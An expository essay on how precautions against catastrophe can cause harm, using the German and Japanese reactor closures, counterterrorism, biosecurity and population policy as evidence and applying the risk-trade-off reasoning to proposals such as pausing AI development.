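# Harms caused by measures to prevent catastrophe, and what they imply for AI safety proposals

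## What counts as harm caused by a precaution

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan stopped its reactors one after another. Power companies burned imported coal, oil and gas instead, and electricity prices rose. Economists who later studied the price rises concluded that more people died in cold weather than would have died with the reactors running.

A *precaution* is a measure that people take before a catastrophe to make it less likely or smaller, such as stopping the reactors or fitting a smoke alarm. The *target risk* is the catastrophe that the precaution is meant to prevent, here a second reactor accident. A *countervailing risk* is a risk that the precaution itself creates or increases, here death from cold. *Substitution* is switching to another activity because a precaution stops the original one or makes it more expensive, as when the Japanese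 companies switched from uranium to fossil fuel. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the precaution, which nobody observed, here what would have happened if Japan had kept its reactors running.

Proposals to make artificial intelligence safer are precautions in this sense. For example, a government might pause the training of large models, or a company might filter out questions about dangerous pathogens. Most such measures are too new to have much of a record, so evidence of the harm they could do has to come largely from older attempts to prevent rare disasters.

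Doctors have long known that treatment can injure patients, and they call such injuries "iatrogenic". Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, applied the idea to government. He also showed how easy it is to get the comparison with the counterfactual wrong. Workers who clean up toxic waste sites sometimes die on the job, but the cleanup causes only the deaths beyond those that would have occurred in the jobs they would otherwise have had. Counting every death would overstate the harm.

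### Four kinds of harm

The plainest kind of harm is direct injury, where the measure itself hurts someone. Airbags save adults in crashes but have killed small children. Vaccines make a few recipients ill. A police chase after a suspect who might commit another crime can end in a collision that kills a bystander. The injuries in these examples, which are Wiener's, are accidental, but a measure can also injure people on purpose. A state that forcibly sterilises people to hold down the birth rate deliberately injures each of them, and one that locks up suspects to prevent an attack protects others by taking away the suspects' liberty.

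A precaution can also cause harm through substitution, when people respond to it by turning to something else that is dangerous. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls these dangers "substitute risks". His examples include a ban on asbestos, which sends manufacturers to other materials that may also cause cancer, and a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water. If the cost of meeting the limit closes a small water company, its customers may dig private wells, where the arsenic may be worse. The amount of harm depends on what people turn to. Closing nuclear reactors does more harm if a country replaces them with coal plants than if it replaces them with wind farms.

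A *forgone benefit* is a good that people would have had if the precaution had not blocked or delayed it. The standard case is the "drug lag", in which long testing before approval protects patients from bad medicines but also delays their access to good ones.

Accounts of these harms most often go wrong on public fear, because some of it would have arisen without any measure. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the Soviet Union moved about 400,000 people. Sunstein quotes a complaint that officials should have weighed the anxiety, depression and suicides against whatever harm the move prevented. The complaint is right, but a woman who believes that fallout has already poisoned her may become depressed whether or not she is moved. The relocation caused the distress of losing home and work, and any extra dread that came from seeing the evacuation, but not the dread that the accident had already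 caused. To separate the two, a researcher would need to compare the people who moved with equally frightened people who stayed. The same distinction applies to travellers who gave up flying after the attacks of September 2001. The government's measures account for those who were put off by the new security queues, but not for those who feared hijackers.

Every precaution costs something, and poorer people tend to die younger, so an analyst can convert any expense into deaths. Wiener objects to mixing such figures with countervailing risks. He imagines a country whose citizens shower every morning. The time and hot water are costs, while slipping in the tub is a countervailing risk, which would remain if the water were free and might even increase if people showered faster to save water. The Japanese deaths are hard to classify under his distinction because they came about through a price.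 But it was the price of one particular good, which people need to keep warm, and the measure led to those deaths much more directly than expenses in general shorten lives by making people poorer. It seems right to count them, and to be warier of a death toll computed from a budget alone.

### Is a forgone benefit a harm?

Philosophers disagree about what counts as harm caused by a precaution, and the answer affects how we judge proposals to slow down AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. On this view, a delay harms the people who die waiting for treatments that advanced AI might have provided. A supporter of delay can reply that disease killed them, and that failing to produce a cure in time does not count as harming a patient.

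A forgone benefit can count as a harm under the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015) defends in *Harm*. On this account, an event harms a person overall if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so forgone benefits need no special exception. Hanna gives the example of a patient who will die without a certain medicine. A thief steals the medicine while someone is bringing it to her, and she dies. The thief only stopped a benefit from arriving, but it would be strange to say that he did her no harm.

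The philosopher Ben Bradley offers a much-discussed counterexample to this definition, in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been, so the definition appears to imply that Batman has harmed him. Bradley finds that implausible, since he thinks merely failing to benefit a person does not harm him. Hanna accepts that Robin suffers a harm, but thinks it is a very small one, and that we resist the word because we like to reserve "harm" for acts we already think wrong. Even if the present were a large sum of money, the definition would measure only the size of Robin's loss, not how strong a reason Batman had to give it to him.

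Another philosopher, Justin Klocksiem, distinguishes harm from failure to benefit by how close the better outcome was. We tend to call it harm when someone stepped in to stop an outcome that was already on its way, and a failure to benefit when the outcome needed a further intervention that nobody made. This test is helpful for policy, though it gives no sharp answers. A regulator who holds back a finished and effective drug is close to the thief's case, and a ministry that declines to fund a laboratory is much further from it. A pause in AI development falls somewhere between them, because the state stops work in progress but the cures are several uncertain steps beyond that work.

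It may also matter who owns the medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses cases in which someone removes a barrier that would have stopped a harm, such as an enemy who takes away a firefighter's net while a man is falling towards it. Matthew Hanser puts these cases in a separate category, "preventing people from being saved". He regards this as morally equal to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse when the person who takes away what the victim needs does not own it. By that standard, a state that blocks other people's inventions has more to justify than one that declines to spend its own money on them. It may well have a justification, because untested drugs sometimes kill, and blocking a drug prevents any harm it would have done as well as any cure.

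Seana Shiffrin, whose view Rabenberg sets out in *Harm*, rejects the comparison on which all this depends. She takes a harm to be a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. Dying of an untreated cancer would presumably qualify, but missing a windfall usually would not. Alastair Norcross holds that an act is never harmful in itself and only leaves someone worse off than one alternative would have, and perhaps better off than another. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary notion of harm against him. Whoever is right, Norcross's approach is useful for estimating the effects of a policy, because anyone using it has to name the alternative. A pause in AI development might look bad compared with careful development but good compared with a reckless race.

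Much of the disagreement is about blame. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) separates principles about whether a harm exists from principles about who is responsible for it, so an analyst can address the harm first. If a patient died who would have lived with a drug that a rule delayed, her death belongs in the estimate of the rule's effects. Such deaths should be counted separately from those a precaution causes directly, such as deaths from airbags, because their number is usually harder to know. The estimate can leave open whether the regulator wronged the patient.

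### Why harm is hard to attribute

A successful precaution may look like waste because the disaster it prevented never happens. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for missing the iceberg. His paradox is that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give him afterwards. He reports a critic who called the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer and skin cancer exaggerated because the disaster never came. One reason it never came was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. However, nothing happens after a needless precaution either, so an uneventful decade doesn't prove that the measure worked. Some harms caused by precautions are easy to identify. When an airbag kills a child, the death certificate lists the cause. But forgone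 benefits, like prevented disasters, have to be inferred. No death certificate in Japan listed "reactor shutdown" as the cause, and a patient who dies for want of an unapproved drug seldom knows that the drug exists.

The other difficulty is how people collect their cases. Someone who looks for precautions that did harm can find many without learning how often precautions do harm. Estimating that would require a list of precautions drawn up without regard to how they turned out. Wiener offers his own long list of examples to show that such trade-offs are common, but he does not vouch for each one and expects that some are exaggerated. He also thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had, overall, helped more than hurt, though he admits that this is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different rules. A collection of failures also leaves out unintended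 benefits. Sunstein notes that some regulation brings "ancillary benefits" by reducing risks it was not designed to address. Harmful cases can still show how the damage came about, how large it grew, and sometimes who foresaw it.

### The four regimes

Nuclear safety is the effort to prevent reactor accidents that spread radioactive material over a wide area. Its measures range from design rules and licences to the closure of whole fleets of reactors, and they include evacuation after an accident. Because reactors supply electricity, restricting them often means that other power sources are used instead.

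After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, governments tightened airport screening and widened surveillance. In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq, citing weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. The possible harms of these counterterrorism measures include deaths and losses of liberty, such as the *chilling effect*, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear being watched or punished.

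Biosecurity aims to keep dangerous diseases from spreading, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attacker. American law restricts who may hold *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. Officials have also restricted *gain-of-function research*, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Emergency vaccination, another biosecurity measure, exposes healthy people to a small risk to protect against an outbreak that may never come.

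Coercive population policies were a response to a widespread fear in the 1960s and 1970s that births would outrun the food supply and cause mass famine. Governments promoted contraception, which many people wanted, but some went on to pressure or force people into sterilisation. The people harmed were often poor and had little say in the matter.

### Kinds of evidence

Every claim that a precaution caused harm needs a counterfactual, and the source of that counterfactual depends on the kind of evidence. In theoretical work it comes from reasoning alone, so a formal argument can show that a precaution could defeat its own purpose, and under what conditions, but not that any precaution has actually done so.

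A *natural experiment* uses an outside event or rule change to compare affected places or periods with unaffected ones, which are used to estimate what would have happened otherwise. If nothing else separates the two groups, this is the best evidence available that a precaution caused *excess deaths*, meaning deaths above the number expected under the counterfactual. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and the result may hold only for that place and time. Long-run reconstructions estimate how a country or the whole world would have fared over decades under a different policy, for instance with more reactors and fewer coal plants. They can estimate the effect of an entire policy, which a natural experiment seldom can, but they depend heavily on what the modeller assumes people would have built instead.

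Patient records show who died, when, and after what treatment or journey. Researchers can also use them to count the *life-years* lost, each one year of one person's life, so that the death of a frail patient with months to live counts for less than the death of a child. But some sick patients would have died anyway, and Wiener points out that a patient's decline after treatment does not prove that the treatment caused it, since the most fragile patients often need the riskiest care. He describes a large study of New York hospitals in which trained reviewers followed a fixed protocol to separate injuries caused by care from those caused by the illness. Few evacuations or mass vaccinations have been studied as carefully.

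Official inquiries draw on testimony and on documents that outsiders may never see. They are good at establishing what was done to whom and whether officials had sound reasons at the time, but less reliable on what would have happened without the precaution. They also overrepresent failures, because governments mostly convene them after something has gone wrong. Research records, such as publications, grants and laboratory registrations, can show that scientists left a field after a new rule, but not what they would have discovered had they stayed.

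The remaining method is to compare forecasts with outcomes. If a critic predicted in writing that a measure would do a particular harm, later readers can check whether it did, and hindsight is less likely to distort the account. But Tabarrok's paradox applies to these critics too. When officials heed the warning and soften the measure enough to prevent the harm, the critic looks like an alarmist.

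## Theories of how precautions backfire

### Learning by trial and error

In the 1980s, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* that taking risks has done much to make life safer. Nobody can foresee every effect of a new drug or machine, so people discover many of its dangers only by using it. They notice and correct small mistakes, and what they learn protects them from bigger ones. Wildavsky opposed "trial without error", a policy that allows nothing new until someone has shown that it will do no harm. Nobody can show this without trying the thing, so the policy prevents the trial and leaves existing hazards in place. For example, a town that refuses a new water treatment until every doubt is resolved remains exposed to the hazards in its current water.

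Wildavsky therefore preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it, to anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent dangers. If the predictions are poor, a society spends its money on dangers that never arrive and has less left for the one that nobody predicted. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review, describes a free society as one where many people take small steps into the unknown, some of which end badly, and everyone else learns from the results. A Cato Institute review argued that Wildavsky had weakened his own complaint about exhaustive drug testing by paying too little attention to how much new drugs and diagnostic methods had achieved.

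A bigger difficulty is that people learn from an error only if it becomes apparent fairly soon, stays small and can be traced to its cause. Asbestos cancers appeared decades after exposure, when builders had already put the material into buildings all over the world. The people harmed are also often not the ones who chose the experiment or profited from it.

Wildavsky himself accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. The following year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within days, Wildavsky (1979) denied in *Trial Without Error* that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest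 Risk of All", since it only suggested that risk is part of life. A better answer is that people could learn from the accident, because it wrecked the reactor but released little radiation, and the American industry overhauled its training afterwards. That answer would not cover an accident that left nobody to learn from it.

### Who bears the new risk

While Wildavsky was mostly concerned with safety gains that precautions prevent, Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) deals mostly with new harms that precautions cause. It classifies these harms by whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, by Rascoff and Revesz, reproduces the resulting grid, shown here with examples.

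| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | *Risk offset*: a ban on cyclamate sweeteners sent consumers to saccharin, which also came under suspicion of causing cancer | *Risk transfer*: airbags save adults in crashes but kill some children |
| Different kind of harm | *Risk substitution*: a flame retardant in pyjamas protected children from fire but raised their risk of cancer | *Risk transformation*: cleaning up a toxic site spares the neighbours cancer but exposes workers to accidents |

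"Risk substitution" has a special meaning here, since substitution in the ordinary sense can produce any of the four results.

The grid helps explain why officials overlook some side effects. An agency that works to prevent cancer will probably notice a new cancer among the people it protects, but another agency is responsible for accidents on a building site. The people who bear a transferred risk may also have had no say in the decision.

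When a precaution transfers risk from one group to another, counting the lives saved and lost doesn't settle whether it is justified. Wiener cites American figures showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children by early 1997. The airbags saved far more people than they killed, but ethics committees in medical research commonly ask whether each participant's risk is justified by a benefit to that same participant, and a device that endangers children to save adults would fail that test. Sometimes a better design avoids the trade-off. Weakening the airbags would have saved children but let more adults die, whereas moving children to the back seat and fitting airbags that adjust to the occupant protects both groups. Graham and Wiener call this a "risk-superior" move.

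### A principle that forbids every option

The precautionary principle, which appears in many treaties and laws, holds roughly that governments should act against a possible danger before there is scientific proof of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes interpretations ranging from rules for making decisions to procedures. Sunstein does not object to weak versions, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. He criticizes a strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible danger to people or nature, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

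In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". The principle forbids any course that might do serious harm, unless someone can show that it is safe. Leaving a technology alone might do serious harm, so the principle forbids that. But regulating it might also do serious harm, by taking away a benefit or pushing people towards something worse, and nobody can prove otherwise. The principle therefore forbids regulation too, along with every compromise in between. For example, genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but banning them might keep cheaper and healthier food from poor countries. Naval exercises might injure whales, but cancelling them might leave the navy unready.

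Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to guide so many people because they see only some of the risks. A loss bothers them more than a missed gain, and vivid dangers such as air crashes come to mind more easily than heat waves. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and to forget that a regulation has effects beyond its target.

This argument counts against any rule that treats all possible harms alike, but it does not show that a particular ban does more harm than good, and governments do not usually apply so strong a rule. The European Commission's guidance of 2000, most of which Sunstein approves of, calls for examining the benefits and costs of both action and inaction. A regulator who follows it has to consider how large each risk is.

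### The net effect

A simple formula expresses the comparison:

Net effect = reduction in target risk − sum of countervailing risks

Wiener argues that risk managers should try to make this difference as large as possible. Each risk is a probability multiplied by a loss. Suppose that a precaution lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe from p₀ to p₁, and that the catastrophe would kill L people. Suppose it also raises the probabilities of other harms by q₁, q₂ and so on, and that these would kill M₁, M₂ and so on. Then the number of lives it saves each year, on average, is

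N = (p₀ − p₁) × L − (q₁M₁ + q₂M₂ + …)

If N is negative, the precaution kills more people than it saves.

Rascoff and Revesz object that analysts who look for bad side effects and ignore good ones will always be biased against regulation. The United States tightened limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust to clean the air, but the limits also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Lives saved this way should be added to N in the formula. Wiener (2020) points out in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* that *Risk vs. Risk* had also called for counting both good and bad side effects.

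Deciding where to stop counting effects is harder, since every effect has further effects. Rascoff and Revesz cite an estimate by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney that each $7.25 million of regulatory cost, in 1980 dollars, may cause one death by making people poorer. They class such deaths with other countervailing risks, despite serious doubts about the methods used to estimate them. Wiener keeps the two separate. He would stop adding effects when the expense and delay of studying another one would outweigh the harm from the mistake it might prevent.

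Substitution can turn a gain into a loss, as an example with invented numbers shows. A country's reactors have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, so closing them saves 10 lives a year on average. Closing them also makes electricity more expensive, which kills 2 people a year in cold homes. Replacing all the lost power with coal would kill another 40 people a year through air pollution, while replacing it with wind would kill nobody. N is therefore 10 − 2 = 8 lives saved a year if the country builds wind farms, and 10 − 2 − 40 = −32 if it burns coal.

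If coal supplies a share s of the replacement power, N = 8 − 40s. With the other figures fixed, closing the reactors therefore saves lives only if coal's share is below one fifth. Above that, closure causes more deaths than it prevents. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 200 a year, however, closure would save lives even if coal replaced all of the reactors' output. An analyst who knew the fuel but not the accident risk could use a break-even analysis to find the risk above which closure saves lives, which is about 1 in 240 a year with coal alone.

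### Feeling protected

People sometimes take more risk once they feel protected, which economists call *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. A safety device makes a crash less deadly at any given speed, so a driver has less reason to go slowly. He speeds up until saving more time is no longer worth the extra risk. The added speed cancels part of his safety gain and puts pedestrians, whom the device does not protect, in more danger.

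In a simple model, compensation can more than cancel the gain from safety work. A company chooses the intensity, C, with which it uses a dangerous technology, after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S), which falls with C and rises with S. The company gets a value of C + 1 if disaster is avoided, where 1 is what it would have without the technology, and nothing otherwise. It therefore picks the C that maximises (C + 1) × e^(−C/S), which is C = S − 1 when S is above 1.

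When the amount of safety work, S, is 2, the company chooses a level of 1, and the chance of disaster is 39%. Doubling S to 4 would cut that chance to 22% if the company stayed at level 1, but it moves up to level 3, and the chance rises to 53%. The company has made no mistake by its own standards, because it accepts more danger in return for a larger benefit. Outsiders who would suffer in the disaster but get none of the benefit are worse off.

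The perverse result depends on the company always having more to gain from going further. If level 3 were the most it could use, raising S to 8 would cut the chance of disaster to 31%. Aviation seems closer to this limited case, because passengers gain little from reckless flying, and crashes per flight have fallen greatly. An AI company that expects large profits from each more capable model may be closer to the case with no limit.

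People can also compensate for a precaution by taking more risks because they overestimate how much it protects them. Rascoff and Revesz call this a "lulling effect". The economist Kip Viscusi argued that child-resistant caps led parents to leave medicines within children's reach. The geographer Gilbert White had argued in 1942 that dams encouraged people to settle on flood plains, so that floods killed more people overall. Rascoff and Revesz think the lulling effect raises serious methodological questions. It is easy to assert, since almost any safety measure might make somebody careless.

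### Looking threatening

Protective measures can also alarm other people. John Herz, a scholar of international politics, named this problem the *security dilemma* in 1950. Suppose a government that fears attack builds a missile shield only to protect its cities. Its rival cannot see that intention, and the shield would also help a country that struck first, by stopping the missiles fired in return. The rival therefore builds more missiles. The first government takes these as proof that it was right to be afraid and enlarges the shield. Although both sides wanted only to be safe, war may now be more likely, or deadlier, than if neither had started building. Fear of such a spiral helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences by treaty in 1972.

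The rival's response is a countervailing risk in the formula, and it may make the catastrophe that the defence was meant to prevent more likely. Robert Jervis, who developed the theory in 1978, argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defences against biological weapons are often hard to tell from preparations for an attack. A scientist who wants to know whether a vaccine works against a modified pathogen may have to make that pathogen, and foreign intelligence officers may not believe that she is only testing a vaccine. But the theory does not show that restraint is safe, because the rival may really be planning an attack, and going without a defence could then be the worse mistake.

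### When there is no second try

Wildavsky's exception for unrecoverable errors has become a central argument for precautions against the worst catastrophes. Wiener accepts it, although he has spent decades cataloguing the side effects of regulation. He thinks the case for acting in advance is strongest for disasters that could end civilisation, because they are too rare to give regulators any practice and too destructive for anyone to wait for one and learn from it. They also arouse less sympathy than a single identifiable victim.

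Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a measure that lowers its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Even if the measure's ordinary side effects were certain to kill 5,000 people, it would still save lives on balance. Counting future generations strengthens the case for it. Many people would also accept a worse average outcome to avoid a small chance of a large loss. Sunstein observes that most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average.

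Sunstein criticizes the strong precautionary principle but defends a narrower one for catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters even at a low probability, that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and that regulators often cannot assign probabilities at all. For harms that are irreversible but poorly understood, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) recommends buying an "option", which means paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A pause in AI development could be such an option if developers could resume afterwards.

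Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to AI. They argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, because experts disagree about its probability but generally agree that it is above zero. That is a low bar, since almost anything has some chance of leading to disaster. If extinction is also treated as an unbounded loss, any reduction in its probability outweighs any finite harm. The argument would then justify every measure that had some chance of working, no matter how many people it killed.

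The word "irreversible" also needs care. Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way. The death of a patient waiting for a delayed drug is irreversible too. Extinction is different because nobody would remain to correct the policy. But some learning is usually possible beforehand. Engineers can study near misses and the failures of smaller systems, although this helps only as far as the small failures resemble the large one.

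### Catastrophes on both sides

The argument from irreversible loss can fail when the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a treaty banning advanced AI lowers the chance of an AI disaster by 1 in 1,000, but that enforcing it raises the chance of an equally deadly nuclear war by 2 in 1,000. The treaty then does more harm than good, however large the loss. When the two losses are equal, the sign of N depends only on which probability changes more, and the size of the losses affects only its magnitude. If both losses are infinite, the formula subtracts one infinity from another and the result is undefined, which brings back the paralysis that Sunstein described. Wiener therefore insists that even precautions against extinction need an assessment of what he calls "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs".

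A defender of the treaty can fairly reply that anyone can imagine it leading to a disaster, and that a mere possibility should count for less than a danger with a plausible path and some evidence behind it. The risk the treaty is meant to prevent must meet the same standard. The argument from irreversible loss is therefore strong against ordinary drawbacks, such as more expensive electricity or a delayed product, but it gives a precaution no special advantage when the precaution might itself make another catastrophe more likely. In that case, the decision depends on small changes in the probabilities of events that may never have happened, and these changes are very hard to estimate.

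### What only measurement can settle

These theories alone cannot show how often precautions backfire. Whipple acknowledged in *Redistributing Risk* (1985) that nobody knew how often regulation merely moved a risk elsewhere, but thought that many if not most safety measures worked without any conspicuous shift in risk. Later reviews of alleged false alarms provide some evidence on the question.

Theory also cannot show how large an effect is, even when the mechanism is clear. In 1992 an American court considered whether stricter fuel-economy standards would cause more deaths by making large, safer cars more expensive. The answer depends on how many buyers would switch to small cars or keep their old cars, and on how much more dangerous those cars are. The judges disagreed about whether the regulator had already addressed the question adequately.

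Ground-level ozone damages the lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet light, so reducing it could increase skin cancer and cataracts. In 1999 an appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to take this into account. Rascoff and Revesz report that the agency did so and concluded in 2001 that the extra harm was negligible compared with the health benefits of cleaner air. The economists Randall Lutter and Howard Gruenspecht objected that the agency had given the scientific evidence too little weight and had not updated its risk assessments.

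## Natural experiments: closed reactors and slower airports

The reactor closures after Fukushima and the baggage checks that American airports introduced in 2002 are good natural experiments in substitution. An earthquake in Japan determined the timing of the first German closures, and an Act of Congress set the deadline for the baggage checks. Neither date depended on local people's health or the price of coal that year.

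### Coal in place of reactors

Before 2011, Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Gerhard Schröder's government had planned to close them all by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later postponed the last closures into the 2030s. After Fukushima, Merkel restored the 2022 deadline. Eight older reactors stopped in March 2011 and never restarted, one more closed in 2015, and another closed in 2017.

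In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated how other power stations would have run if those ten reactors had stayed open until the end of 2017. They began by comparing hours of similar demand in the year before the first closures and the year after. After the closures, reactors produced about 5 gigawatt-hours less in each hour. Hard-coal plants produced 2 to 3 more and gas plants about 2 more, while plants burning lignite, a low-grade brown coal, added about 1 when demand was low.

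That method is reasonable for a single year. By 2017, though, coal had become cheaper relative to gas, many old plants had retired, and renewable capacity had doubled. Any of these changes would have affected which plants ran. The health damage also depends on which plants burn the coal, because some emit more per unit of electricity and some have more people living nearby. Hourly records for individual plants began only in 2015.

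The economists therefore trained a random forest, a machine-learning program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017. It used electricity demand, the weather, each plant's fuel costs and the availability of other plants to predict how much of its capacity each plant would use each hour. They treated cross-border power lines as plants too, so that imports could fill a gap in supply. They then ran the program twice over the years 2010 to 2017, first with real conditions and then as if the closed reactors were still running at 80% of capacity on average. In the second run, they subtracted the reactors' output from the demand that the other plants had to meet. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the closures' effects.

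On records held back from training, the program accounted for 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% in their annual output. This is a good result, but it applies only to a Germany with the phase-out, because all the training records come from after 2011. There are no records of a Germany without the phase-out to test the program against. The method probably still works, because subtracting a few gigawatts from demand leaves levels that were common on quiet days in the training records, but it does not give ordinary margins of error.

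According to the model, the closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year. Hard coal replaced just over half of it, imports about a fifth and gas about a sixth, with lignite making up most of the rest. Germany's total output of coal power doesn't show this effect because it stayed roughly level between 2010 and 2017. Without the closures, the country would have burned less coal as its wind and solar power grew.

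To estimate deaths from coal, Jarvis and colleagues multiplied each plant's extra fuel by its reported emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles. They then applied published estimates of the health damage from such emissions, many of them from a report by Europe Beyond Coal, which campaigns to close coal plants. This gave about 1,100 early deaths a year, which they valued at $7.9 million each, or $8.7 billion in total. Higher operating costs added $1.6 billion, climate damage $1.8 billion and illness $0.2 billion. After subtracting $0.2 billion for the nuclear waste and accident risk avoided, they put the total cost at about $12 billion a year.

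The economists calculated the 1,100 deaths by multiplying a predicted amount of smoke by an assumed number of deaths per tonne; they did not count them from German death records. They also made a second estimate from pollution monitors near the plants, counting only people who lived within 20 kilometres. That put the cost of deaths at $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 people at the same value per life. They call the two results consistent and prefer the larger because it includes more pollutants and covers a wider area. That preference is sensible, since fine particles travel a long way, but the twofold difference gives some idea of how uncertain the number is.

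The money figure is less stable than the death figure because it depends on the value assigned to each life. Replacing $7.9 million per life with the $3 million used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lowers the total from about $12 billion to $6.4 billion but doesn't change the number of deaths.

The journal version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), puts the cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year. Even the top of that range is well below the earlier figure, which comes to nearly 11 billion euros at 2017 exchange rates. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), a summary for a general audience, mentions two differences that might help to explain the fall. The data now run to 2019, and the estimate allows for the possibility that the phase-out hastened investment in renewables. But a similar allowance in the 2019 paper took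 only $1.8 billion off the total, so it is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A lower value per life could have reduced the estimate more. Neither the article's abstract nor the summary gives a reason for the drop or a number of deaths. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the 2019 draft, so it would be a mistake to pair it with the later costs.

Other estimates cover the whole phase-out, which ended in 2023. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) puts the avoidable deaths at 5,800. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, puts them at 19,200, and a revised edition raises this to 24,000. WePlanet assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost power, whereas in the 2019 model coal of both kinds replaced about two thirds. Pineda and colleagues attribute 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to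 the phase-out, and WePlanet's first edition attributes 730 million. Both the carbon and the deaths differ by a factor of a little over three, so the two groups seem to disagree mainly about how much coal the reactors would have displaced, and hardly at all about how deadly coal is.

Electricity prices rose by only a few euros per megawatt-hour after the closures of March 2011 and soon returned to their original level, as DIW (2021), an economic research institute in Berlin, noted. Defenders of the phase-out cite this, but wholesale prices were falling for other reasons, so it does not show that the closures had no lasting effect. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that prices from 2011 to 2017 were about 4% higher than they would have been with the reactors running. Most of the harm they describe came from air pollution rather than higher prices.

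The estimated cost also depends on the counterfactual. The economists' baseline is Merkel's earlier policy, under which the reactors would have kept running. Compared with Schröder's plan, which required all of them to close by 2022, the 2011 decision would probably look less costly.

### Expensive electricity and cold homes

In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) tracked electricity prices in 21 large Japanese cities, home to 28% of the population, from 2007 to 2014. Each region then had a single electricity company, which needed the government's permission to raise household rates. Prices therefore jumped when officials approved an increase, and households could not have caused the jumps by using more power.

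Price increases depended largely on how much nuclear power a region had lost. Before the accident, reactors supplied 44% of the electricity in Hokkaido, 28% around Tokyo and none in Okinawa. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 33% in Hokkaido and 38% around Tokyo, but only 14% in Okinawa. Shikoku was one exception. It had been almost as dependent on reactors as Hokkaido, but it replaced them mostly with cheap coal, and its prices rose much less.

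A 10% price rise led households to cut their electricity use by about 3% about two months later, after the first higher bill arrived. The cut was clearer in winter than in summer. Most Japanese homes outside the north use electric air conditioners for heating, so using less power in winter generally means a colder room.

Neidell and colleagues found that each hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028% compared with an hour of mild weather, or about 0.7% for a full day. A 10% rise in the price of electricity made this effect about a third larger. At milder temperatures, the price had no detectable effect on deaths, as one would expect if cold rooms were responsible for the extra deaths.

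The economists calculated from these estimates that freezing weather killed 1,683 people a year in the 21 cities, and that 320 of them would have lived if prices had not risen. That is 1,280 deaths over four years. Dividing by the cities' share of the population gives more than 4,500 for the whole country.

The national figure is less reliable than the one for the cities. It depends on the assumption that people elsewhere use electricity in the same way, die of cold at the same rate and have the same weather. Their weather does differ, since some live in mountain villages and others in Okinawa, where it does not freeze.

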